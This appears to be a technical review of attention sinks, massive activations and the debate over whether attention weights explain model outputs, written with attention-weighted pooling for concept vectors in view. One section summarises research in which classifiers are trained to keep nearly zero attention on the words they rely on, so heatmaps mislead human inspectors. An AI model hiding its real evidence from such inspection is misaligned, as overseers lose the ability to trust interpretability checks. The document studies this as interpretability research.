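An attention weight does not depend on the token's value vector. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the outputs of attention, which do. It uses Flux, a model that generates images from text, to find the parts of an image that show a concept such as "cat" or "sky".

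The method adds a token for each concept and processes it with the weights the model normally uses for the prompt. The concept tokens can attend to the image and to each other, but the image cannot attend to them, so they don't change it. In each layer, the method takes the dot product between the attention output of every image patch and that of every concept. A softmax over the concepts then makes each patch's scores sum to 1, and the final map averages these scores over the last 10 of 18 layers.

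The researchers tested the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images in which people outlined the main object. Accuracy is the percentage of the image that a method correctly classifies as object or background. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and outlined regions, as a percentage of the area that either covers. CLIP is a model that matches images with text.

| Method | Model | Accuracy | Overlap |
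|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs (ConceptAttention) | Flux | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| Attention weights | Flux | 74.9 | 59.9 |
| Attention rollout | CLIP | 73.5 | 55.4 |
| Attention weights | CLIP | 67.8 | 46.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two methods on Flux, where using outputs instead of weights raised the overlap by 11 points. On images from another dataset with several kinds of object per image, the overlap was 51.4% with outputs and 27.0% with weights. Removing the softmax over concepts lowered the overlap for attention weights on the first dataset from 59.9% to 49.9%, perhaps because some patches receive much attention for every concept.

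A version for text could compare each token's attention output with that of an added concept word. Like a concept score, this score would measure how closely the token matches the concept, so it could contain the same noise as the hidden states it is meant to weight.

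## Why attention gathers on first tokens and punctuation

In most language models, one token, usually the first, receives much of the attention regardless of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and attention-weighted pooling can give it most of the weight. Commas and full stops also attract attention, but they can hold information about the words before them, so a large weight on a comma is not necessarily a mistake.

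### Weights that must sum to 1

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) described the pattern in BERT. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model, most of them 128 tokens long, with a separator token after each of two paragraphs. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two separators would receive 1/64 of it, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

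Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when its usual function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. Gradients also indicated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators would barely affect BERT's predictions. The separators were probably not collecting a summary of each paragraph for other tokens to read, because they gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other and so took in little of the text.

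*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" and traced the behaviour to the softmax. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot give zero weight to every token, even when none matches its query. Suppose the BOS token of a 400-token passage scores 8 and every other token scores 0. The softmax then gives the BOS token a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 399) = 0.88. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 10, it gets 0.87 and the BOS token's weight falls to 0.12.

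Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

The first token suits the role of attention sink because every later token can attend to it. It is also a stable anchor because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes, no later token can change its state through attention. This sink effect adds to the position bias in how much attention tokens receive.

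An experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that the first tokens matter because of their position, not their meaning. To save memory, they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. With line breaks in place of those four tokens, perplexity was 5.60.

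### Massive activations

The hidden state of a sink often contains a few extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two largest entries in a hidden state of LLaMA2-13B had magnitudes of 1,264 and 781, while the median was 0.4. Both were at the first token, and they appeared in the same two of the state's 5,120 dimensions for every text.

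The massive activations work like learned constants. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average over 100 texts instead left perplexity at 4.88.

Some models have massive activations at other tokens too. In LLaMA2-7B they appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B at several delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". In most models they arise within a single early layer and persist until the last few layers. LLaMA2-7B, for instance, has them from layer 2 to layer 30. Pooling at a middle layer is therefore most exposed to them.

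A token can have a long hidden state but a short value vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B had a much longer hidden state than other tokens but shorter key and value vectors. This happens because each layer normalises a hidden state before computing queries, keys and values from it. Normalising divides the state by the typical size of its entries. For the first token, the result has two large entries and almost nothing elsewhere, and the value matrix maps it to a short vector.

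The sink attracts attention even though its key vector has a small norm, because the key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Gu and colleagues fed models a single token repeated many times. In the LLaMA and Mistral models, the sink disappeared because every token had the same hidden state as the first, so attention spread across all of them.

### The size and causes of the sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention across the layers of a standard model, and 83% in layer 21.

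Barbero and colleagues report that almost 80% of attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token for a typical prompt. In their detailed results, they instead report the percentage of heads that direct at least 0.8 of their attention to that token on average. This was 46% for the 8B model, 73% for the 70B model and 78% for the 405B model. The last figure implies that the BOS token receives at least 0.78 × 0.8 = 62% of attention on average, so 80% is plausible but doesn't follow from the percentage of heads.

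"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention sinks help keep token states distinct. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the states can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the BOS token adds little to a state, which slows the mixing. In an experiment on Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' states much more widely when the BOS token was removed. This shows that the sink limits mixing in a trained model, but not that training produces sinks for this reason.

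Barbero and colleagues trained small models and found that sinks were almost absent with training sequences of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) appears to contradict this. It concludes that sinks let a model ignore distant text when only nearby words are useful, and that they become unnecessary in models trained only on long-context sequences. The results may be compatible, because Barbero and colleagues joined documents to make their training sequences, so a longer sequence could contain more unrelated text to ignore.

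Changing the attention mechanism can remove the sink. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the gate can shut off a head's output without a sink. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. It also improved the model's predictions and added less than 2% to the running time. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, and found no sinks in models with up to a billion parameters.

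However, softmax may not fully explain why attention gathers on the first token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention. The paper derives attention-like weights from Mamba's computations. The first token dominates all others in these weights, increasingly so in deeper layers. Because the weights come from a different computation, the result is only an analogy to attention sinks in transformers.

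Researchers also disagree about how sinks depend on massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that some forms of normalisation eliminate massive activations but leave the sink in place. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama, and concludes that the causal link depends on the architecture. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the activations to one feed-forward network, where the value of a single input dimension determines whether a token develops them. Because a model can have a sink without massive activations, attention share and hidden-state norm need to be checked separately before pooling.

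### What a head takes from a sink

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a large weight can contribute little to the output if its value vector is short. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05, while a content word has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The sink contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the content word contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, five times as much.

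Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this product in BERT, using the length of each value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. Separators, commas and full stops had large attention weights but generally made small contributions. Weight and length tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

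This supports the idea that attending to a sink amounts to doing nothing, but some researchers doubt that sinks carry no information. *BOS Summary*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis for the claim that the sink encodes global information. In a causal model, the state of a BOS token cannot depend on the input, so the claim could only apply to information that is the same for every input, or to sinks at other tokens.

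Image models without a causal mask offer a better test, since any token can collect information from the whole image. Some include extra "register" tokens, which attract much of the attention. Sun and colleagues replaced the registers' states at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models, so the models needed little image-specific information from the registers.

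### What a sink does to a pooled vector

Attention-weighted pooling multiplies the attention weight by the hidden state instead of the value vector. The sink's short value vector therefore doesn't limit the sink's contribution to the pooled vector, and its long hidden state increases that contribution.

As a rough estimate from the LLaMA2-13B measurements, the sink's two largest entries alone give its state a length of √(1,264² + 781²), or about 1,490. If the entries of an ordinary state are normally distributed with a median magnitude of 0.4, its length is about 42. With weights of 0.8 and 0.1, the sink contributes 0.8 × 1,490 = 1,192 to the pooled vector and the content word contributes 0.1 × 42 = 4.2. The sink therefore contributes about 280 times as much as the word to the pooled vector, even though the word contributed five times as much as the sink to the head's output.

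To see when this matters, let w be the sink's weight, s its hidden state and r the weighted average of all other states, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1. The pooled vector is

z = w s + (1 − w) r.

If w = 0.5, the first part has a length of 745 and the second has a length of at most about 21. The pooled vectors of any two passages then have a cosine similarity above 0.99, however different the passages' content is.

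This is harmless for DiffMean if w and s are the same in every passage. Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean cancels the term w s and leaves the difference between the r vectors multiplied by 1 − w. That vector is shorter but has the same direction. A linear probe can also correct for a constant offset, although numbers of such different sizes can make it harder to train.

The sink distorts DiffMean when its average share differs between positive and negative passages. Suppose the share is 0.52 in positive passages and 0.50 in negative ones, and the concept shifts r by 2 along its own direction. Ignoring all other differences, DiffMean gives a vector with a component of 0.02 × 1,490 ≈ 30 along the sink's state and only 0.48 × 2 = 0.96 along the concept, so it points almost entirely along the sink. This vector might still separate the two groups if their shares differ reliably,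 but adding it to hidden states would add very little of the concept. This could be one reason Agarwal found that attention-weighted pooling detected concepts well but barely steered two of the three models.

The sink's share of attention can vary for several reasons. It depends partly on the content, because a head that finds a match takes weight away from the sink, as in the softmax example. Gu and colleagues also found that fewer heads have a strong sink when texts are longer. In LLaMA2-7B, a passage with a full stop or line break has two tokens with massive activations instead of one. By the separation formula, even small variations in the weight on an extreme state can obscure a sparse concept.

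The state is exactly constant only if every passage starts with the same token. Across Sun and colleagues' 100 texts, the largest entry in LLaMA2-13B had a standard deviation of 14.6. That is about 1% of its average size, but more than twenty times the standard deviation of a typical entry.

Uniform averaging has a milder form of the same problem, because it gives the sink a weight of 1/T in a passage of T tokens. A sink with norm 1,490 contributes a vector of norm 5.0 to the average of 300 tokens and 3.0 to the average of 500. DiffMean can therefore include the sink's direction whenever positive and negative passages differ in length.

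### Three remedies and their costs

The table continues the example by showing how much the sink and the content word each contribute to the sum before the weights are rescaled. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the two contributions.

| Method | Sink | Content word |
|---|---|---|
| Head's own output | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Attention weights | 1,192 | 4.2 |
| Attention weights, first token dropped | 0 | 4.2 |
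| Attention weight × value length | 60 | 8.4 |
| Attention weights, states scaled to length 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attention weight × value length, states scaled to length 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

**Dropping the first token.** The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token and divide the other weights by their sum. This loses no information about the passage if the first token is a BOS token. An ordinary word's state would be lost, although later states may contain some of the same information. Sinks at other positions remain. A rule that drops any token whose state has a norm, say, ten times the passage's median would catch those with massive activations, but someone has to choose the threshold.

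The BOS token should stay in the model's input and be excluded only from pooling. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a BOS token always in first position. Removing that token from the input eliminated the sink but raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Hidden states from a model impaired in this way would be a poor basis for a concept vector.

Rescaling also magnifies the weights that remain, so it is better to average the heads before dropping the sink. Suppose one head gives 0.98 to the sink and 0.02 to a comma, while another gives 0.2 to the sink and 0.8 to "dull". Averaging the heads, then dropping the sink and rescaling, gives "dull" a weight of 0.98. Dropping the sink and rescaling within each head before averaging gives the comma and "dull" 0.5 each, because an almost inactive head then counts as much as an active one.

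Excluding special tokens and rescaling the remaining weights also makes attention harder to interpret, because the rescaled weights show how attention is distributed among the words but not how much they received in total. *A Primer in BERTology*, a 2020 review of research on BERT, notes that many studies exclude special tokens from their analysis, and warns against drawing conclusions from the remaining attention if those tokens matter to the model.

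**Weighting by value length.** Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector brings the weights closer to the tokens' contributions to the head's output. This requires the value vectors and output matrices, and some extra computation for every head. It does not solve the problem in the example by itself, because the sink's state is about 35 times longer than the word's, so the sink still contributes seven times as much.

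Rarer words also tend to have longer value vectors. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its value vectors, but only 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. Weighting by value length therefore favours rare words. This could help with a concept tied to unusual vocabulary but hurt with concepts such as causation or contrast, which are often expressed with common words like "because" and "but".

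Normalising the hidden states, by dividing each one by its length, prevents a few huge entries from dominating. The sink still has most of the weight, and variation in its share adds noise. In the DiffMean example, normalising reduces the component along the sink from 30 to 0.02 and the component along the concept from 0.96 to 0.023. The cosine similarity between the DiffMean vector and the concept direction rises from 0.03 to 0.75. Dropping the sink as well would raise it to 1.

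Normalisation discards any information in the length of ordinary states. It also puts the concept vector on a different scale from the model's own states, so steering with it requires a new multiplier.

Very large entries can overflow even before any of these steps. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, published in 2025, reports that activations in Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, beyond the range of a common 16-bit number format, and became infinities. If a stored state contains an infinity, uniform averaging passes it on to the pooled vector.

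### Punctuation as a sink or a summary

Punctuation may attract attention because it acts as a sink or because its hidden state summarises the clause before it. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's deepest heads attend heavily to commas and full stops. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens generally contributed little to the heads' outputs, which suggests that they are sinks. But the correlation between their attention weights and the lengths of their value vectors is weak (−0.25), so some punctuation marks may have both a large weight and a long value vector.

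Tigges and colleagues found commas of this kind in Pythia-2.8b. In their stories about people who love or hate parties, they examined the heads that pass information to the repeated name and the word "feels" near the end. These heads attended mainly to the comma after the relevant person's preference, and less to the words stating it. The pattern held when the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so the commas were not empty sinks. Further interventions showed that the heads relied partly on information stored at the commas.

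On natural film reviews, replacing each comma's entire state with the average comma state reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points, while removing only the sentiment direction from the commas reduced it by 18. This suggests that most of what the commas contributed to the task was sentiment. A large weight on such a comma is therefore correct in the sense that sentiment can be decoded from the comma's state. Sentiment can also collect at ordinary words, as it did in GPT-2 Small at the word "movie" in the template reviews' phrase "Conclusion: This movie is".

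Later experiments by Chauhan and colleagues limit how far this generalises. In some layers of GPT-2, the states of punctuation marks were both sufficient and necessary for correct answers. In Gemma, they were sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but the model could also answer correctly without them. Evidence from GPT-2 is therefore a poor reason to trust the weight on a comma in a newer model.

Removing all punctuation before pooling is risky because it may discard tokens that hold summaries along with the attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop has massive activations, which makes it a sink, but a later full stop in the same passage could hold a summary. A hidden state with a very large norm and a value vector with a small norm suggest that a token is a sink. A hidden state with an ordinary norm and a concept score that differs between positive and negative passages suggests a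 summary, and dropping that token would remove part of the signal that pooling is meant to collect.

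## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The studies that started the dispute examined an attention layer that pools the token states of a recurrent network, so they are directly relevant to attention-weighted pooling.

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates its state after each one. Most of the models in these studies read the text in both directions, so the state at every token could contain information from the whole text. The attention layer gave each state a score, turned the scores into weights with a softmax and summed the weighted states. A final layer then predicted the label from this pooled vector alone.

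In these models, training adjusted the attention weights to predict the label, and information could reach the output only through the pooled vector. Neither is true of a single attention head in a current language model, so attention weights were more likely to explain the output in the older models.

### Agreement with gradients, and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models on seven binary classification tasks, two sets of question-answering tasks, and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

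They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with how much the output changes when that word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table gives some of the average τ values. The last column is for a model that computed each word's state from that word alone.

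| Task and predicted class | Leaving words out, recurrent | Gradients, recurrent | Gradients, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, negative | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Stanford film reviews, positive | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Diabetes in hospital records, positive | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Baseball or hockey posts, baseball | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.68 |

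A τ of 0.44 means that attention and gradients order about 72% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings from gradients and from leaving words out agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

The last column suggests why attention weights and gradients agreed poorly. An attention weight applies to a state, which in a recurrent network also contains information about other words, whereas the gradient measures the effect of the word itself. When the states did not mix words, the two agreed much better. A weight that fits the state but not the word may still work well for pooling.

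In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times for each text. In one film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The shuffles changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classification output by at most 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste". They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. The main exception was the diabetes task, where changing the weights usually changed a positive prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few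 tokens in those records are very reliable signs of diabetes.

### Removing the most attended states

A large weight can have little effect if the token's state resembles the others. Suppose the final layer computes a score from the pooled vector with a dot product. If a token has weight w, removing it and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 changes the score by

w × (average score of the other states − score of the token's state),

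where the average uses the other tokens' weights. A token with weight 0.5 and a score of 2.0, among others that average 1.9, changes the pooled score by only 0.05. A token with weight 0.1 and a score of 8, among others that average 1, changes it by 0.7. The attention weight supplies only one of the two factors.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how a model's output changed when they removed states at the attention layer. Removing them there left the other states unchanged. They used one dataset of questions sorted into ten topics and three datasets of reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Some of their models had one attention layer over all the words. Others pooled words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and for these they tested only the second step.

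Removing the single most attended state usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but in the large majority of documents it did not change the predicted label. The researchers then removed states in descending order of weight until the label changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with three others: random, by the gradient with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. With a linear final layer, the gradient for a token depends on how strongly its state favours the predicted label over the alternatives, which the attention weight does not measure.

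Removals in order of attention weight often changed the model's label sooner than removals in random order, but ordering by gradient worked better. In ten of the 16 models whose states mixed several words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by a combination of attention weights and gradients was often slightly better still.

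In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the state ranked highest by attention changed the label more often than removing only the state ranked highest by gradient. The advantage of gradients therefore came mainly from documents where several states had to be removed to change the label.

With every order tested, it sometimes took surprisingly many removals to change a document's label. In some of the recurrent models with attention over words, the median document kept its label until nearly every state was gone, although the softmax had given most of them tiny weights. Labels changed sooner when each state could draw only on neighbouring words, and much sooner when each state came from a single word. In these single-word models, ranking states by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent networks spread the evidence from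 a few words over many states.

When evidence for the label is spread across many token states, weighted pooling also has less advantage over uniform averaging. If hundreds of states each hold enough evidence for the label, no ranking can isolate a small decisive set, and almost any weights will give a useful pooled vector.

### Uniform weights, frozen weights and a trained adversary

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but objected to their search for alternative weights. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces them to a single number, so many different weights will give the same result. The search also chose weights for each text separately, without using the part of the model that computes attention, so it didn't show that any model would produce such weights.

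Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained the same recurrent network with its weights fixed at 1/T, to compare learned weights directly with uniform averaging. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. On two news classification tasks, learned weights raised F1 only from 0.960 to 0.964 and from 0.934 to 0.942. They dropped both tasks because attention can hardly explain the output of a model that does about as well without it.

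Next they trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. On the Stanford reviews, the copies produced similar attention weights. For records without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between copies, so an adversarial search's ability to find different weights is less impressive.

They also tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that had learned them. They froze the recurrent network's attention weights and used them to pool the states of a simpler model that processed each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should have been no more useful to this model than uniform ones.

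Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete recurrent model that imitated the original's predictions but was rewarded for different attention weights. Unlike the earlier search, this required one set of parameters that worked for all texts. The table gives the F1 scores. The adversary rows use a single setting for the strength of the reward for different weights.

| Model | Pooling weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford reviews | IMDb |
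|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent | Adversary's own | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Separate words | Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words | Learned | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words | From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
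| Separate words | From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The weights from the recurrent model beat both uniform weights and the weights the simpler model learned on all four tasks. The largest gain was on the diabetes task, where F1 rose from 0.404 to 0.753. Its records average 1,858 tokens. If only a few of those tokens indicate diabetes, this is the sparse case, where the separation formula predicts the largest benefit from unequal weights. On the Stanford reviews, which average 19 tokens, the gain was 0.012.

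The two models with uniform weights also show how much the states matter. On the diabetes task, the recurrent model reached 0.706 and the simpler model only 0.404. A recurrent network trained with uniform weights can learn to copy evidence from a few words into many states, which makes up for much of the dilution. A language model whose states are pooled only after training cannot adapt in this way.

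On IMDb, the adversary matched the original model's F1 of 0.905, although its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69. At a divergence of 0.691, its F1 was still 0.885. But when the simpler model used the adversary's weights, its F1 was only 0.700, far below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take this drop as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that the adversary loses. The drop also shows that the label could be decoded from the states the adversary weighted heavily, even though a reader would not have marked the words at those positions. The anaemia task was an exception. The adversary's weights reached an F1 of 0.932 there, perhaps because they stayed closer to the original ones.

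### What each side meant by explanation

Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to identify the inputs responsible for the output, and they took it as a sign of failure if very different sets of weights could give the same output. Serrano and Smith required only that the weights rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the network had processed those states earlier.

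Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which only need to make sense to people. They argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. On this view, alternative weights are a problem for someone who wants a single faithful explanation, but not for someone who wants a plausible one.

The experimental results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Training an adversary confirmed that very different weights can support nearly the same predictions, although Jain and Wallace's separate search for each text made this look easier than it is. Learned attention weights are not arbitrary, because another model could use them. However, the largest weights don't reliably mark the most important states, since using gradients to select states produced smaller decisive sets in many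 documents.

Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which the label depends on one small segment of the input. They showed that a trained model can predict the label accurately even when its attention does not point to that segment. Training methods that encourage sparse attention weights reduced the problem.

### Different weights with the same result

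Some of this ambiguity is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) give 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6. All the weights that give 1.6 have the form

(0.4 + c, 0.6 − 2c, c), with c between 0 and 0.3.

The second token has the largest weight, 0.6, when c = 0, but no weight when c = 0.3. We therefore can't tell from the output alone which token received the most attention, or whether the second token received any.

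In a transformer, each value is a vector of d_v numbers, so keeping a head's output fixed places d_v equations on its attention weights. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds one more. With T tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least T − d_v − 1 independent directions without affecting the head's output. For a text of 400 tokens and value vectors of 64 numbers, the size in BERT, that is at least 335 directions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for any head, different weights can give the same output once the text has more than d_v + 1 tokens.

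The proof doesn't show that the alternatives are very different from the actual weights. Weights can't be negative, so a weight that is already near zero can hardly be reduced. If a head puts almost all its weight on one token, its alternatives may therefore hardly differ from its actual weights.

The argument also covers only whether other weights would give the same output, not whether the head could produce them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that this ignores how a head computes its weights, and finds that whether the weights are unique depends strongly on the dimension of the key vectors. If the keys are fixed and the query has 64 dimensions, changing the query can vary the weights on 400 tokens in at most 64 independent ways, although 400 weights that sum to 1 could otherwise vary in 399.

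Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call what remains effective attention. In the example, it is (0.11, 0.23, 0.34) for both sets of weights, and multiplying these by the values 1, 2 and 3 again gives 1.6. The third token now ranks first, although it had the smallest weight in (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). These numbers no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they cannot be read as shares of attention.

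In BERT, attention and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts became longer. Effective attention removed the peak at separator tokens in the middle layers, which fits the evidence that these tokens act as sinks. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes efficient attention, another correction that removes the ambiguity but keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

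This ambiguity also affects pooling in a language model. Value vectors have far fewer dimensions than hidden states, so two sets of weights can give a head the same output but produce different pooled vectors. Suppose the three tokens have hidden states (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the head's value is just the first number. Both sets of weights above give a head output of 1.6, but the pooled hidden states are (1.6, 0.2) and (1.6, 0.4). If the second number measures the concept, the second set of weights gives twice the concept score of the first, and the head's output provides no basis for choosing between them.

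### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether a model can rely on words to which it pays almost no attention. For each task they listed words that the model needed for high accuracy, such as "he" and "she" in a task built from short biographies of physicians and surgeons. They had selected the biographies so that gender helped predict the profession. During training they added a penalty,

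−λ log(1 − m),

where m is the total attention on the listed words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If half the attention goes to these words, the penalty is 0.69λ. At 1% it is only 0.01λ.

The table shows results for a recurrent model with λ = 0.1. The second column gives the accuracy of models that could not use the listed words, and the last two columns give accuracy followed by the share of attention on those words.

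| Task | Without the words | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender, from a biography | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
| Sentiment of a review with an irrelevant sentence added | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
| Admission, from a reference letter | 74.7% | 77.5%, 4.9% | 76.9%, 3.9% |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence because its labels came from the pronouns, so a model that ignored pronouns could not have reached 100% accuracy. In the physician task, people who saw the manipulated attention weights believed the model did not use gender.

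Recurrent connections let the model move the information to neighbouring states and attend to those instead. Pruthi and colleagues also tested a model without these connections, in which each state came from a single word. On the physician task, a stronger penalty reduced attention to the gender words from 51.4% to 1.3%, while accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 96.2%. When information couldn't move between words, the models tended to lengthen the vectors of the listed words. A vector whose weight falls from 51.4% to 1.3% must be about 40 times as long to contribute as much as before.

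Hiding the words did not always work. On the sentiment task, where the listed words made up almost half the text, the model without connections fell to 48.4% accuracy when its attention to those words dropped to 8.7%.

Developers don't normally train language models with this penalty, so the experiment shows what attention weights can conceal but not how often this happens. Such concealment is also a greater problem for heatmaps than for pooling. The penalised models still made their predictions from a weighted sum of token states, so that sum contained the gender information even when the weights on "he" and "she" were close to zero. Applying the same weights to other vectors, or scaling every state to the same length first, could lose that information.

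### The argument for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question using attention to find the important input words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. The goal in most papers in the dispute was to tell a developer which words mattered for a prediction. Saliency methods estimate this directly, and they usually account for the whole computation from the input words to the output. Attention reflects only one step of that computation, and the states at that step may already mix information from many words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since one could use the gradients themselves.

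The main practical advantage of attention weights is that the model already computes them. Computing a gradient takes one additional backward pass, but some researchers consider this too little extra computation for the advantage to matter.

They also discuss whether text classification was the right test. Other researchers had found that random attention weights barely affect text classifiers, while uniform weights substantially reduce the quality of machine translation, so results from classifiers may not apply to tasks where attention is essential. But even in translation, where visualising attention first became popular, saliency methods were better than attention weights at matching words with their translations.

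The states in a recurrent network are often very similar, so one attempt to make attention more faithful trained them to be more diverse. Bastings and Filippova report that this made the weights better at identifying states whose removal changed the decision. This agrees with the removal formula, since removing a state with a large weight has little effect when all the states have nearly the same score.

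Saliency methods also have problems. Removing a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason rather than because the word was important. Some methods give unreliable results, and a list of word scores doesn't show how words interact.

For pooling, the more relevant evidence is Serrano and Smith's experiment, in which gradients often beat attention at ranking the states themselves.

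### Attention in present language models

In current language models, attention weights are even less directly connected to the output. A large weight in one head may not affect the next word if later layers don't use what that head adds.

For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. The researchers measured attention to the parts of the instruction at the step where the model used or avoided the word, and averaged it over heads and layers. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, attention to that word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

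The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information can come from but not how the model uses it. The result is stronger evidence against averaged attention than against attention in general, because averaging over all heads can hide the few that respond to an instruction.

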